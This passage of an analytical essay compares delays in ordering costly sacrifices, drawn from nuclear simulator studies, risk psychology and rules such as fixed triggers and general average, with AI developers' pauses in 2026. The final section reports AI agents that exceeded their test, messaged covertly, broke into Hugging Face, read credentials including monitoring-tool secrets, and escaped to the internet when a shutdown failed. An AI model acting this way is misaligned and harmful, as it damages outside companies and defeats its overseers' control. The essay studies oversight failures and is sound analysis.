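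The weak pump gave crews the kind of cheaper remedy that encourages reluctance, and the stuck gauges hid the need to act. The researchers introduced the two faults together, so the number of late crews cannot show how much each contributed. Across their scenarios, Liao and colleagues saw operators follow procedures word for word, and some waited for conditions to worsen enough to meet a written criterion. The researchers suggest that operators did this to save mental effort under stress, and do not blame concern for the plant.

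Most of the analysts expected many crews to be late in the harder version, but even more were late than they predicted. Many also assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second, but the late crews acted soon after the first. This is slight evidence against reluctance, because a crew determined to save the plant might have kept waiting. However, the evidence that the crews had to act was also stronger by then.

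Ten crews are too few to measure a small risk. If 10% of all crews were late in the simpler version, a sample of ten would still contain no late crews about 35% of the time. The result from the harder version is more informative, because seven late crews out of ten would be very unlikely if the underlying rate were low.

Another Halden scenario tested the effect of misleading information alone. A relief valve had stuck partly open, and crews had five minutes to order a backup valve closed. All seven crews whose indicator showed the relief valve as open acted in time, while all seven whose indicator wrongly showed it as closed were late. Closing the backup valve would have sacrificed nothing, so the misleading indicator was enough to delay the crews.

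### Four crews in the United States

In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), four crews from a US nuclear plant faced a loss of feedwater on a training simulator. Three of the four emergency feedwater pumps failed. The fourth appeared to be delivering full flow, but an open valve was diverting the water away from the steam generators, and the control room had no indicator for that valve.

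Each crew had 45 minutes after the reactor shut down to start feed and bleed, and all four did so in time, taking about 10, 12, 16 and 17 minutes. They spent about three-quarters of that time working out that they had lost all their feedwater. After opening the procedure for lost cooling, they took between two and a half and five minutes to start feed and bleed.

Three of the crews suspected the open valve and sent someone to check it. All three started feed and bleed before their colleague had closed it, one of them by only a minute. The researchers had arranged for every attempt to restore feedwater to fail until feed and bleed was running, so the crews could not have avoided it by waiting, but they did not know that. Like the supervisor at Davis-Besse, they had a cheaper remedy under way, but they started feed and bleed without waiting for it to work.

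Training may explain why. The plant had previously found such valves in the wrong position, and all four crews had practised similar situations. They trained for a loss of feedwater at least every two years. The only notable mistake was that one crew forgot to stop the reactor's coolant pumps before starting feed and bleed, which the researchers put down to "self-imposed urgency". An engineer on the crew noticed within a minute.

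The operators complained more about the tube rupture that followed. It occurred as soon as they restored feedwater, in the steam generator that received it. Three crews recognised the rupture but could not yet start the procedure for it because they were still working through higher-priority ones. Some operators said they felt they were in a no-win situation and were tired after a long scenario. Three of the four crews missed the 40-minute limit for controlling the leak, for reasons unrelated to the equipment's value.

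The table sets these tasks side by side. "Sacrifice" means that the action would have contaminated a real plant.

| Study | Task | Sacrifice? | Information | Crews late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | Feed and bleed, simpler version | Yes | Clear | 0 of 10 |
| Halden | Feed and bleed, harder version | Yes | Two gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Halden | Closing the backup valve | No | Indicator right | 0 of 7 |
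| Halden | Closing the backup valve | No | Indicator wrong | 7 of 7 |
| United States | Feed and bleed | Yes | Flow reading misleading | 0 of 4 |
| United States | Stopping coolant pumps and protecting their seals | No | Obscured by other alarms | 4 of 4 |
| United States | Controlling the tube rupture | No | Obscured by feedwater flow | 3 of 4 |

The tasks differed in time limits and difficulty, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But crews were late only when they had poor information, and they were late at least as often on tasks that involved no sacrifice. In simulators, poor information therefore explains far more of the delay than reluctance does.

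### Waiting for an explicit instruction

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) shows more closely how crews make a discretionary decision. The researchers recorded crews on training simulators at two American plants, with up to 11 crews from each plant, and analysed 38 cases.

In one scenario, the plant had lost its feedwater and a relief valve was leaking coolant. The crew could switch on safety injection, which pumps water into the reactor. This would make up for the leak but might delay the recovery of normal cooling. The procedure contained only a caution that operators could use safety injection if conditions "degraded".

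Most crews did not realise that the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. The majority let conditions worsen until the plant met a criterion with clearer instructions. The supervisor at Davis-Besse was waiting for a repair that would have spared the plant, but these crews faced a choice in which both options concerned cooling the reactor. Waiting for an explicit criterion can therefore look like reluctance even when nobody is trying to protect the plant's value.

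### What simulators leave out

Crews in a simulator cannot damage a real plant. Feed and bleed contaminates nothing there, and the instructor can reset the simulator afterwards. A crew that performs poorly may be given more training, but it does not have to explain to the company why its reactor will be closed for months. The supervisor at Davis-Besse had to consider the contamination and long closure that feed and bleed could cause.

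Simulator crews arrive expecting something to go wrong. They know that researchers or instructors are watching, and that an instructor is likely to judge whether they follow procedures. Roth and colleagues, for example, collected their data during scheduled requalification training. Crews also rarely have to take calls from a worried executive or a minister's office. These conditions make it easier to order a sacrifice promptly, so simulators probably understate reluctance.

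Other features of these studies make crews look slower than they would usually be. Liao and colleagues say that their hardest scenarios combined more difficulties than standard risk studies include and would be rare in reality. Some of their time limits were also stricter than usual. The result at Halden, where seven crews were late with feed and bleed, does not show that 70% of real crews would be late.

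### A certain loss or a gamble

Laboratory experiments can test whether people will take a bad gamble to avoid a sure loss. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a typical family's monthly income at the time, and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was chosen by 92%, although its average loss, 3,200 pounds, was slightly larger. When the same amounts were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000.

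The original prospect theory study used imaginary money, and its participants were students and university staff. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated its questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the amounts to local currencies. The results held for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker.

Waiting is the gamble in an emergency, so the experiment seems to predict that operators will wait too long, although the preference for gambling depends on the odds. Kahneman and Tversky also offered 72 people a choice between losing 5 pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, yet 83% chose to lose the 5 pounds, much as people pay for insurance.

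An emergency combines both kinds of gamble. If the repair has only a 10% chance of working, an operator who waits will probably lose the plant, and people facing a likely loss tend to gamble. The experiments therefore predict that excessive waiting will be worst when the repair is unlikely to work, which is when the waiting rule gives the least reason to wait. The small chance of a disaster should make operators less willing to wait, because people tend to give too much weight to unlikely losses described to them.

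That caution may be weaker in people who judge risks from their own experience. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared participants who read the odds with others who learned them by drawing samples. Those who drew samples chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their true odds implied. An operator who has seen hundreds of faults and no meltdowns is probably more like them.

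### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Sacrificing an asset is also unattractive because the person who orders it causes the damage. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill some children. Many participants would not accept a vaccine almost as dangerous as the disease. On average, these participants would tolerate about 5 deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine.

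Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned how common the bias is. They criticised how earlier studies had measured it and found little sign of it in their own. There is better evidence that it affects how people judge others. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a well-known experiment about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it. The 313 participants judged recommending it more immoral than saying nothing, by a little under half a standard deviation. This is a moderate effect, and ratings of the two choices overlapped a great deal.

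If managers and the public blame operators more for harmful actions than for harmful inaction, someone who floods an undamaged reactor can expect more blame than someone who waits for a repair that fails. That expectation would delay a sacrifice even if the operator did not care about the plant. However, operators have a duty to act in an emergency, and people may not excuse a professional's inaction as readily as a diner's silence. Ritov and Baron's experiment also did not test whether people will endanger others to save property, because both choices put children's lives at risk.

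### Commanders with only bad options

Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and their colleagues study emergency commanders, who are closer to plant operators in experience and responsibility. They use the term "decision inertia" for a failure to act when every option looks bad. In *Decision inertia* (2015), they analysed a two-day simulated disaster involving 194 people from 14 organisations, including the police, fire and ambulance services. They examined who communicated with whom and about what, and asked five experts to identify the turning points.

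Delay was associated with three conditions: the decision had no deadline, it involved several organisations, and those organisations lacked a clear common goal. Under these conditions, the teams talked less to one another and looked for information they did not need, so much of the delay probably had no option value. The exercise gives no estimate of how much delay each condition causes, because it had no comparison group and the researchers did not vary the conditions separately.

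Power and Alison also interviewed 31 commanders about difficult incidents. In *Redundant deliberation about negative consequences* (2017), they linked inertia to commanders thinking repeatedly about what might go wrong whichever option they chose. Interviews can reveal worries that a log does not record, but people may remember their reasons differently afterwards.

The commanders were mainly choosing between dangers to people, with no expensive asset to protect. They could still get stuck on a decision, so a long delay before a painful choice does not by itself indicate concern for property. Similar problems arose at Fukushima on the evening of 11 March, when no team took responsibility for the fire engines.

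### Separating the asset from the uncertainty

The simulator and laboratory results are compatible, but they concern different parts of the problem. Simulator crews usually act promptly when their instruments are clear, but they have no real asset to save. Laboratory participants, who gamble to avoid a loss when they know the exact odds, do not have to interpret the state of a plant. An operator in a real emergency has an expensive plant at stake and unreliable information about its condition.

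Misleading instruments and reluctance to sacrifice the plant may reinforce each other. If a gauge is stuck just above the limit, a reluctant crew has a defensible reason to wait, while a crew with nothing to lose might question the gauge sooner. The Halden study could not detect this effect because the simulated plant had no real value in either version.

An experiment could test for reluctance to sacrifice a plant by varying the plant's value and the quality of the information separately. Researchers could tell half the crews that their simulated plant will close for good next month, and the other half that it has just had an expensive refit. Within each group, half the crews would have clear gauges and half misleading ones. If, among the crews with clear gauges, those with the refitted plant waited longer to sacrifice it, the extra delay would measure their reluctance. An imaginary refit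 may not influence crews much, so the researchers might also have to make them pay for the loss, perhaps out of a bonus.

Such a study would need more crews than Halden used. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in lateness from 10% to 30%, researchers would need about 60 crews in each of two groups. If they measured minutes instead of counting late crews, they would need about 17 crews in each group to detect a 6-minute difference, assuming the 6-minute standard deviation of the earlier example. Halden's researchers worked with more than 60 crews between 2002 and 2018, so a study of that size is feasible.

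## Rules that make the sacrifice easier to order

A rule can shorten a delay even when nobody knows exactly what caused it. If a procedure requires a manager to flood the reactor at a certain pressure, it matters less whether he would otherwise have delayed to try to save the plant or to find someone to ask. Four kinds of rule are common, and each removes a different obstacle.

| Kind of rule | Example | Cause of delay it removes |
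|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Start feed and bleed once the steam generators are dry | Doubt about whether the time has come |
| Authority on the spot | Nobody may stop a ship's master from acting to save lives | Waiting for permission |
| Automatic action | Relays cut off customers when the grid is about to collapse | The human decision itself |
| Cheaper sacrifice | Filtered vents, stored fresh water, a shared loss | The size of what is lost by acting |

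### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger is a measured value at which a procedure requires an action. The people who choose it can weigh the loss of the plant against the danger long before an emergency, when no crew is minutes away from finishing a repair. A fixed trigger also protects whoever gives the order, because a manager who followed the procedure is easier to defend if the sacrifice turns out to have been unnecessary.

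TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所 6号及び7号炉 補正に係る指摘事項に対する回答について* (2017), a filing on two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station, gives several triggers for action by the crew. If both high- and low-pressure injection fail and a backup high-pressure system does not solve the problem, the crew starts two low-pressure pumps, then opens eight relief valves to depressurise the reactor. When containment pressure reaches 0.18 megapascals, the crew sprays water into the containment to cool it.

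Simulator crews usually act when a reading reaches a set trigger, as they did at Halden and in the trials by Roth and colleagues. The same trials show that crews may also wait for the trigger when it was meant as the latest moment to act. A good procedure therefore needs a separate, lower trigger for preparation. If containment pressure is rising by 0.1 megapascals an hour and a crew needs 40 minutes to get the vent ready, the crew should start preparing it at about 0.07 megapascals below the venting pressure.

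People can still argue about a trigger. The reading may be unclear, as it was at Davis-Besse. A manager can also accept the reading and ask for two more minutes because the pump is about to start. A trigger makes such a request harder to grant only if the procedure explicitly rules out waiting for a repair in progress.

The Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's *新安全基準（重大事故対策）骨子* (2013), an outline of its new standards for severe accidents, requires operators to set criteria in advance for priority actions to protect the core and containment, including seawater injection, boron injection and venting. Procedures must state the water level, pressure or temperature that calls for each measure. Crews must also have other ways to estimate a reading if a gauge fails, ranked in advance by reliability. At Fukushima in 2011, the water-level gauges read too high, and such a ranking might have made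 staff less willing to trust them.

Some Japanese triggers apply before anything has broken. One example in the outline is shutting down a reactor when the authorities issue a major tsunami warning. TEPCO included this trigger in a June 2020 draft of the safety rules for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, along with a shutdown if forecasters expect heavy volcanic ash in the area. The utility loses electricity sales but no equipment in such a shutdown, so it can reasonably order one at a much lower level of danger than seawater injection.

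### Authority on the spot

American reactor licences set detailed operating limits, and an operator might hesitate to break one even to prevent an accident. In July 1982 the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 to publish a proposed rule on this (Samuel Chilk, *Staff Requirements*, 1982). The NRC presented the proposal as a clarification, so its main purpose was to remove doubt about what operators could do.

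The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no action within the licence that would protect people as well is immediately apparent. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies the companion paragraph, 50.54(y), under which a departure at a working plant must be approved by at least a licensed senior operator. Every shift includes someone with that licence, so the crew need not wait for the regulator or a company executive. The current federal regulations, published online by eCFR, give similarly worded permission to reactors licensed under a newer set of rules.

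The rule gives permission but does not require anyone to use it. It had been in force for about two years when Davis-Besse lost its feedwater, and the supervisor there waited although nobody disputed his authority. Such rules help when an operator believes someone else has to decide, but do little when the operator hopes to avoid the action.

SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, sets a similar rule for ships. It forbids anyone, including the owner and charterer, from preventing or restricting a decision that the master judges necessary to save lives or protect the marine environment. The owner can still replace the master for the next voyage, however, and a master who expects that may call the office before acting. It is hard to measure how much the rule helps, because there is no delay to investigate when a master acts at once.

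### Seawater and venting in Japan since 2011

Yoshida had the authority to use seawater in 2011, but he gave it up at Unit 3 in deference to the prime minister's office, and he kept pumping at Unit 1 only by deceiving his superiors. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) lists two related problems in the response: the division of roles between government and company, and actions for which no organisation was responsible. The second fairly describes the use of the fire engines on the first evening.

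Japan's parliament changed the law on nuclear emergencies in 2012. The prime minister still leads the national response, but can no longer issue instructions on technical reactor safety questions that the law reserves for the regulator. This would make a repeat of the discussion on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office less likely, although it directly protects only the regulator's judgement, not the plant superintendent's.

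The regulator's 2013 outline requires a clear chain of command with ranked deputies, but lets each company decide who orders the use of seawater or venting. TEPCO's 2020 draft puts the site superintendent in charge of the station's emergency headquarters and makes him responsible for deciding how to respond. TEPCO's Tokyo headquarters has a supporting role. A chief reactor engineer, who must remain independent, can give safety instructions, which the superintendent must take into account.

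The draft also requires TEPCO's president to adopt a policy of putting safety before the protection of property, including equipment. A superintendent who floods a reactor can cite that policy, and an executive who objects to the cost would contradict it. The policy is less useful against an executive who presents the same worry as a technical doubt.

Other parts of the draft aim to reduce confusion. A recovery team prepares and operates the portable emergency equipment, a job that was not clearly assigned to any of the twelve teams before. At least 44 emergency staff for Units 6 and 7 must always be on site, with 106 more on call. They must practise at least once a year to show that they can carry out the planned measures.

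The wording now in force may differ from the 2020 draft, because TEPCO was still amending the station's safety rules in January 2024. The draft's severe-accident articles covered only Unit 7, but TEPCO restarted Unit 6 on 21 January 2026. Unit 6 has to meet the same national standards, but no severe accident has tested the rules or the people who would apply them.

### Automatic action

Emergencies on electricity grids often leave no time for a person to decide. The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators carry too much load and slow down. If they slow too far, they disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid within seconds.

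Underfrequency load shedding prevents this by cutting off some customers. Relays at substations measure the frequency and open circuit breakers when it falls below a set value. Engineers arrange the relays in stages, so that each further drop disconnects another group of customers until supply and demand match. Nobody has to diagnose the fault, claim the authority to disconnect customers, or accept the blame. In the 2003 blackout, operators failed to diagnose the fault in time.

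The relays worked in Britain on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, a wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output at almost the same time, and the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Little more than a minute after the first loss, relays disconnected about 5% of demand, cutting off roughly 1.1 million customers. Power companies reconnected them within about 45 minutes. The relays are less effective when the problem is not a shortage of power. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, automatic load shedding operated as designed but could not stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage.

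Relays can also trip when they shouldn't. When a line goes dead, large motors connected to it keep spinning for a moment and generate a fading voltage, which can trigger a relay even though the grid isn't failing. Engineers can guard against this by delaying the relay a few tenths of a second, but a longer delay lets the frequency fall further in a real emergency.

Relays can be worth installing even if they sometimes trip falsely. In a hypothetical grid with 40,000 megawatts of demand, 400 relays each control 10 megawatts, and each trips falsely once a century. If each of the resulting four false trips a year lasts half an hour, customers lose 20 megawatt-hours a year. If the relays also prevent one ten-hour blackout of the whole grid every 50 years, they prevent an average loss of 8,000 megawatt-hours a year, 400 times as much.

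Reactors have automatic systems too. The 2013 outline requires boiling-water reactors to have a system that opens the relief valves automatically when the water level is low and low-pressure pumps are available. Automation does not completely remove the human decision, however. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misled by a level gauge cut back the flow.

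### Filters and fresh water

Another approach is to leave the decision with the operator but reduce the resulting harm. A filtered vent passes gas from the containment through water and other filters before releasing it. These filters usually stop well over 99% of radioactive particles, but the chemically inert gases pass through. The outline requires either a filtered vent or another system for cooling the containment. Workers must be able to operate a filtered vent's valves by hand, with shielding, even after the core has been badly damaged.

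*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that TEPCO has installed filtered vents at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa as one of its lessons from Fukushima. The filters mainly reduce a safety reason for delaying venting, since a smaller release weakens the case for waiting until residents have left, as TEPCO did at Fukushima's Unit 1. They do not reduce the financial loss from injecting seawater into a reactor.

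Enough stored fresh water can make that sacrifice unnecessary. The outline requires plants to have several water sources, such as tanks and reservoirs, with the sea as a further source, and to manage for seven days without outside help. Injecting 25 tonnes an hour, the rate in TEPCO's old procedures for Unit 3, would take 4,200 tonnes over seven days, enough to fill 105 of Fukushima's 40-tonne cisterns. The real need would be smaller, because decay heat falls with time.

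A small reserve of fresh water can be worse than none if it runs out before the seawater line is ready, as it did at Unit 3. To prevent this, the outline requires crews to have hoses and pumps ready for each source and a procedure for switching sources without interrupting the flow. A crew prepared this way can use the fresh water first and still have seawater as a fallback.

### General average

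Merchants and shipowners in antiquity dealt with a similar problem by sharing the loss. Under general average, a maritime rule that Roman law took from Rhodes, everyone with property at risk on a voyage contributes to the loss when someone deliberately sacrifices some of that property to save the rest. The modern York-Antwerp Rules apply this to any extraordinary sacrifice that is intentional, reasonable and made for the common safety. They cover water damage from fighting a fire on board, so if a captain floods a burning hold, the owner of the soaked cargo does not bear the whole loss.

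Suppose a ship worth 60 carries cargo worth 40, and the captain throws goods worth 10 overboard. The loss is 10% of the total value, so each party bears 10% of the value of its own property. The shipowner bears 6 and the cargo owners bear 4 between them. If all the lost goods belonged to one merchant with nothing else on board, she bears 1 and receives 6 from the shipowner and 3 from the other merchants.

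The rule also changes when each party would want to act. Without it, the shipowner would throw cargo overboard at the first sign of danger, because it costs him nothing. The merchant would never agree, because her goods might survive if they stayed on the ship. With the rule, each party gives up a tenth of its property to avoid the risk of losing it all. If the sacrifice is sure to work and there is no cheaper remedy to wait for, they should all prefer it once the chance of losing the ship is above 10%.

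However, the parties on board have no reason to count damage to others unless the law makes them pay for it. If the ship's oil could also ruin a coast worth 900, 1,000 is at stake and the sacrifice is worth making at a risk of just over 1%. Without liability for the coast, the parties would still wait until the risk reached 10%. The York-Antwerp Rules do not share out the cost of pollution.

In principle, the people on the coast could contribute too. Everyone would then bear 1%, so the coast would pay 9, and the parties on board would want to act at the same risk as everyone else. The same arithmetic applies to the waiting rule. If the neighbours of the 2-billion-dollar plant shared its loss in proportion to what they stood to lose, the owner would bear only about 39 million dollars. It would then accept a risk of about 1%, which is the correct limit, even if it were not liable for any of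 the neighbours' losses.

Few people would think that fair, because the neighbours would be paying to escape a danger someone else created. A public fund could pay instead, but an owner who expected compensation might spend less on preventing the emergency. General average partly deals with this problem at sea, since cargo owners can often refuse to contribute if the shipowner's fault caused the danger.

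### Needless destruction

The main objection to these rules is that all of them, even a perfect one, will sometimes destroy things unnecessarily. Suppose managers at the plant with a 1% limit face 100 emergencies exactly at that limit. If they always wait, about 50 repairs succeed and save plants worth about 100 billion dollars, while one disaster causes further losses of 100 billion. Ordering the sacrifice every time would therefore prevent one disaster but destroy about 50 plants that would have survived. Critics will be able to point to all 50, although nobody will be able to identify the disaster that the rule prevented.

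False alarms can add to lost generation, as at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026. The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* reports that an alarm on 12 March indicated a possible electrical leak at Unit 6. TEPCO found no leak. A damaged part between the generator and an earthing device had set off the alarm, and the unit did not resume generating until 22 March. In January, another alarm had interrupted the restart within hours, and TEPCO shut the reactor down on 23 January. Nuclear News' *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026) reports that the investigation found no danger inside or outside the plant. The Japan News' *TEPCO’s Niigata Pref. Nuclear Power Plant Begins Transmitting Power to Tokyo Area* (2026) reports that the reactor restarted on 9 February.

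Commercial operation began about 50 days late, after two postponements, according to Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*. TEPCO lost time and income from these stops, but they did not ruin the reactor, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the company would now use seawater. They suggest that it will halt a valuable plant over an unexplained alarm, at least while it is under national scrutiny.

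Silencing alarms would have its own drawback. A few days before the restart, the station had the opposite fault, when a setting error stopped a control-rod alarm from sounding. TEPCO postponed the restart by a day to check the system (The Japan News, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay*, 2026).

A rule should require stronger evidence for actions that destroy more. A single doubtful reading may justify a halt that operators can reverse in a day, and the same would apply to a rule for halting an AI system. An action that ruins a reactor should need stronger evidence, such as agreement between two of three instruments, which engineers often require. If each instrument has a 1% chance of a false reading and they fail independently, the chance of a false trigger is about 0.03%. But instruments can fail together. In Halden's harder scenario two gauges were stuck, so a two-out-of-three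 rule would have kept the crew waiting.

Regulators can also allow exceptions. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a procedure for unusual cases in which obeying a licence would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety. The plant asks the regulator to temporarily not enforce the requirement. This is sensible when there is time to ask and an outsider judges the request. In a rapidly worsening emergency, letting the plant's own managers grant an exception would bring back the delay that the trigger was meant to prevent.

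## How AI developers acted in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which use software tools and can work for hours without a person directing each step. Their task was ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had not intended them to attack another company.

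Over the following months OpenAI halted tests, training runs and a planned release, and its competitor Anthropic postponed training a new model. A halt here means any deliberate stop, partial or complete, to an AI system's training, use or access to tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, is the most detailed record of the July decisions. It gives many times to the minute, which is enough to apply much of the four-part test, but OpenAI chose what to include.

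### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI saw the first signs more than six weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages on a server that OpenAI had not provided for that purpose, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

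OpenAI could have stopped the agents' activity, as it did three weeks later. It is doubtful whether the staff knew that a stop was necessary. They had recognised that agents were passing messages and moving through the network, but a different team had made the earlier observations. It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the activity, because the on-call staff only gave advice. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity in such incidents.

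The value of the test does not explain well why staff let it continue. A test run uses expensive computing time, but a developer can repeat it, so the main loss from stopping it would have been a delay, perhaps to a release. Under the waiting rule, even a slight chance of an attack on another company would have justified a halt, but the staff probably did not see that risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs from May and June as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, with hindsight.

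OpenAI's decision to resume cyber testing on 7 July is harder to defend. The agents had overloaded the internal server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one, tightened some settings, and restarted the tests about two days after the discovery. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

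When OpenAI restarted the tests, it knew something serious had happened but apparently believed it had fixed the problem. Under the waiting rule, it overestimated q, the chance that the less drastic remedy would work. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the agents' message board, although responders had noticed it on 27 June. If OpenAI had kept the tests off for another week, it would have lost a week of testing. The company may have wanted to keep a release on schedule, but its report contains no evidence of that.

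### From the alert to the shutdown

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

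OpenAI's halt began with a separate warning at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on internal systems. By 14:43, while responders were still investigating, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the warning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule that the company adopted in August. When the most serious kind of alert sounds, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, the rule would have meant a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as one of the most serious, which may not have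 been obvious at the time.

On 20 July OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face, told the company, blocked ExploitGym and cut off much of its research systems' access to outside networks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Shutting down the models took longer. An internal research model had carried out most of the attack, and by 23 July staff reported they had stopped all work with that family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version staff had found.

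There is little sign of reluctance during these days, although it would be easiest to establish then, because OpenAI could shut the models down, knew what they had done, and had its executives following the response. Reduced network access made the models much less dangerous, so a few days' delay mattered less. The extra version found on 29 July also suggests that staff had trouble locating every copy. OpenAI had never planned to release this model and kept the files in restricted storage, so it lost no product and destroyed nothing by shutting the model down.

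### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI also halted work on models that had taken no part in the attack. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Immediately after the attack, it had stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted a large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

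Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers. OpenAI also kept offering GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol.

OpenAI justified keeping Sol on the market by saying that the version customers used had safeguards that the test version lacked. In a later experiment without those safeguards, Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of tests. In another experiment, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce such attempts more than a hundredfold. If these results apply to ordinary use, withdrawing Sol would have sacrificed a product for little extra safety. But keeping it available exposed people, mostly outside the company,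 to greater risk if the safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's tests suggest.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model might have what the company calls Critical cyber capabilities, which require stronger safeguards even during development. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the information about the delay.

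By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. It released the model a few days later, less than a month after announcing the slowdown, even though the evidence of danger had become stronger. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI argued that its safeguards had improved enough in the meantime, and reported that Astra had made no break-in attempts in the tests where Sol had made them 56% of the time.

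OpenAI says that the stricter security requirements involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified them. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company with OpenAI's revenue. Monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. The monitors on Astra will occasionally stop customers' legitimate work, much as a faulty relay can cut off customers' power when the grid is healthy.

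### The second pause

In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the run continued two hours longer than the August rule allowed. The failed shutdown counts as a physical obstacle, like a jammed quench valve. It is unclear why nobody stopped the run by hand sooner.

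OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reports differ on when the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October, which puts the start at 20 September. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* says OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was investigating agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer.

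OpenAI may have stopped the affected run on 20 September and extended the halt to other models on the 25th. The date determines whether OpenAI paused before the public disclosure or within hours after it. A pause that began on the 25th lasted only six days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, which is probably an error for the 20th. If 2 September is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

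When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would not resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards. It used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI described this work in a post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training restarted. Until then, many outsiders probably assumed that training was still paused.

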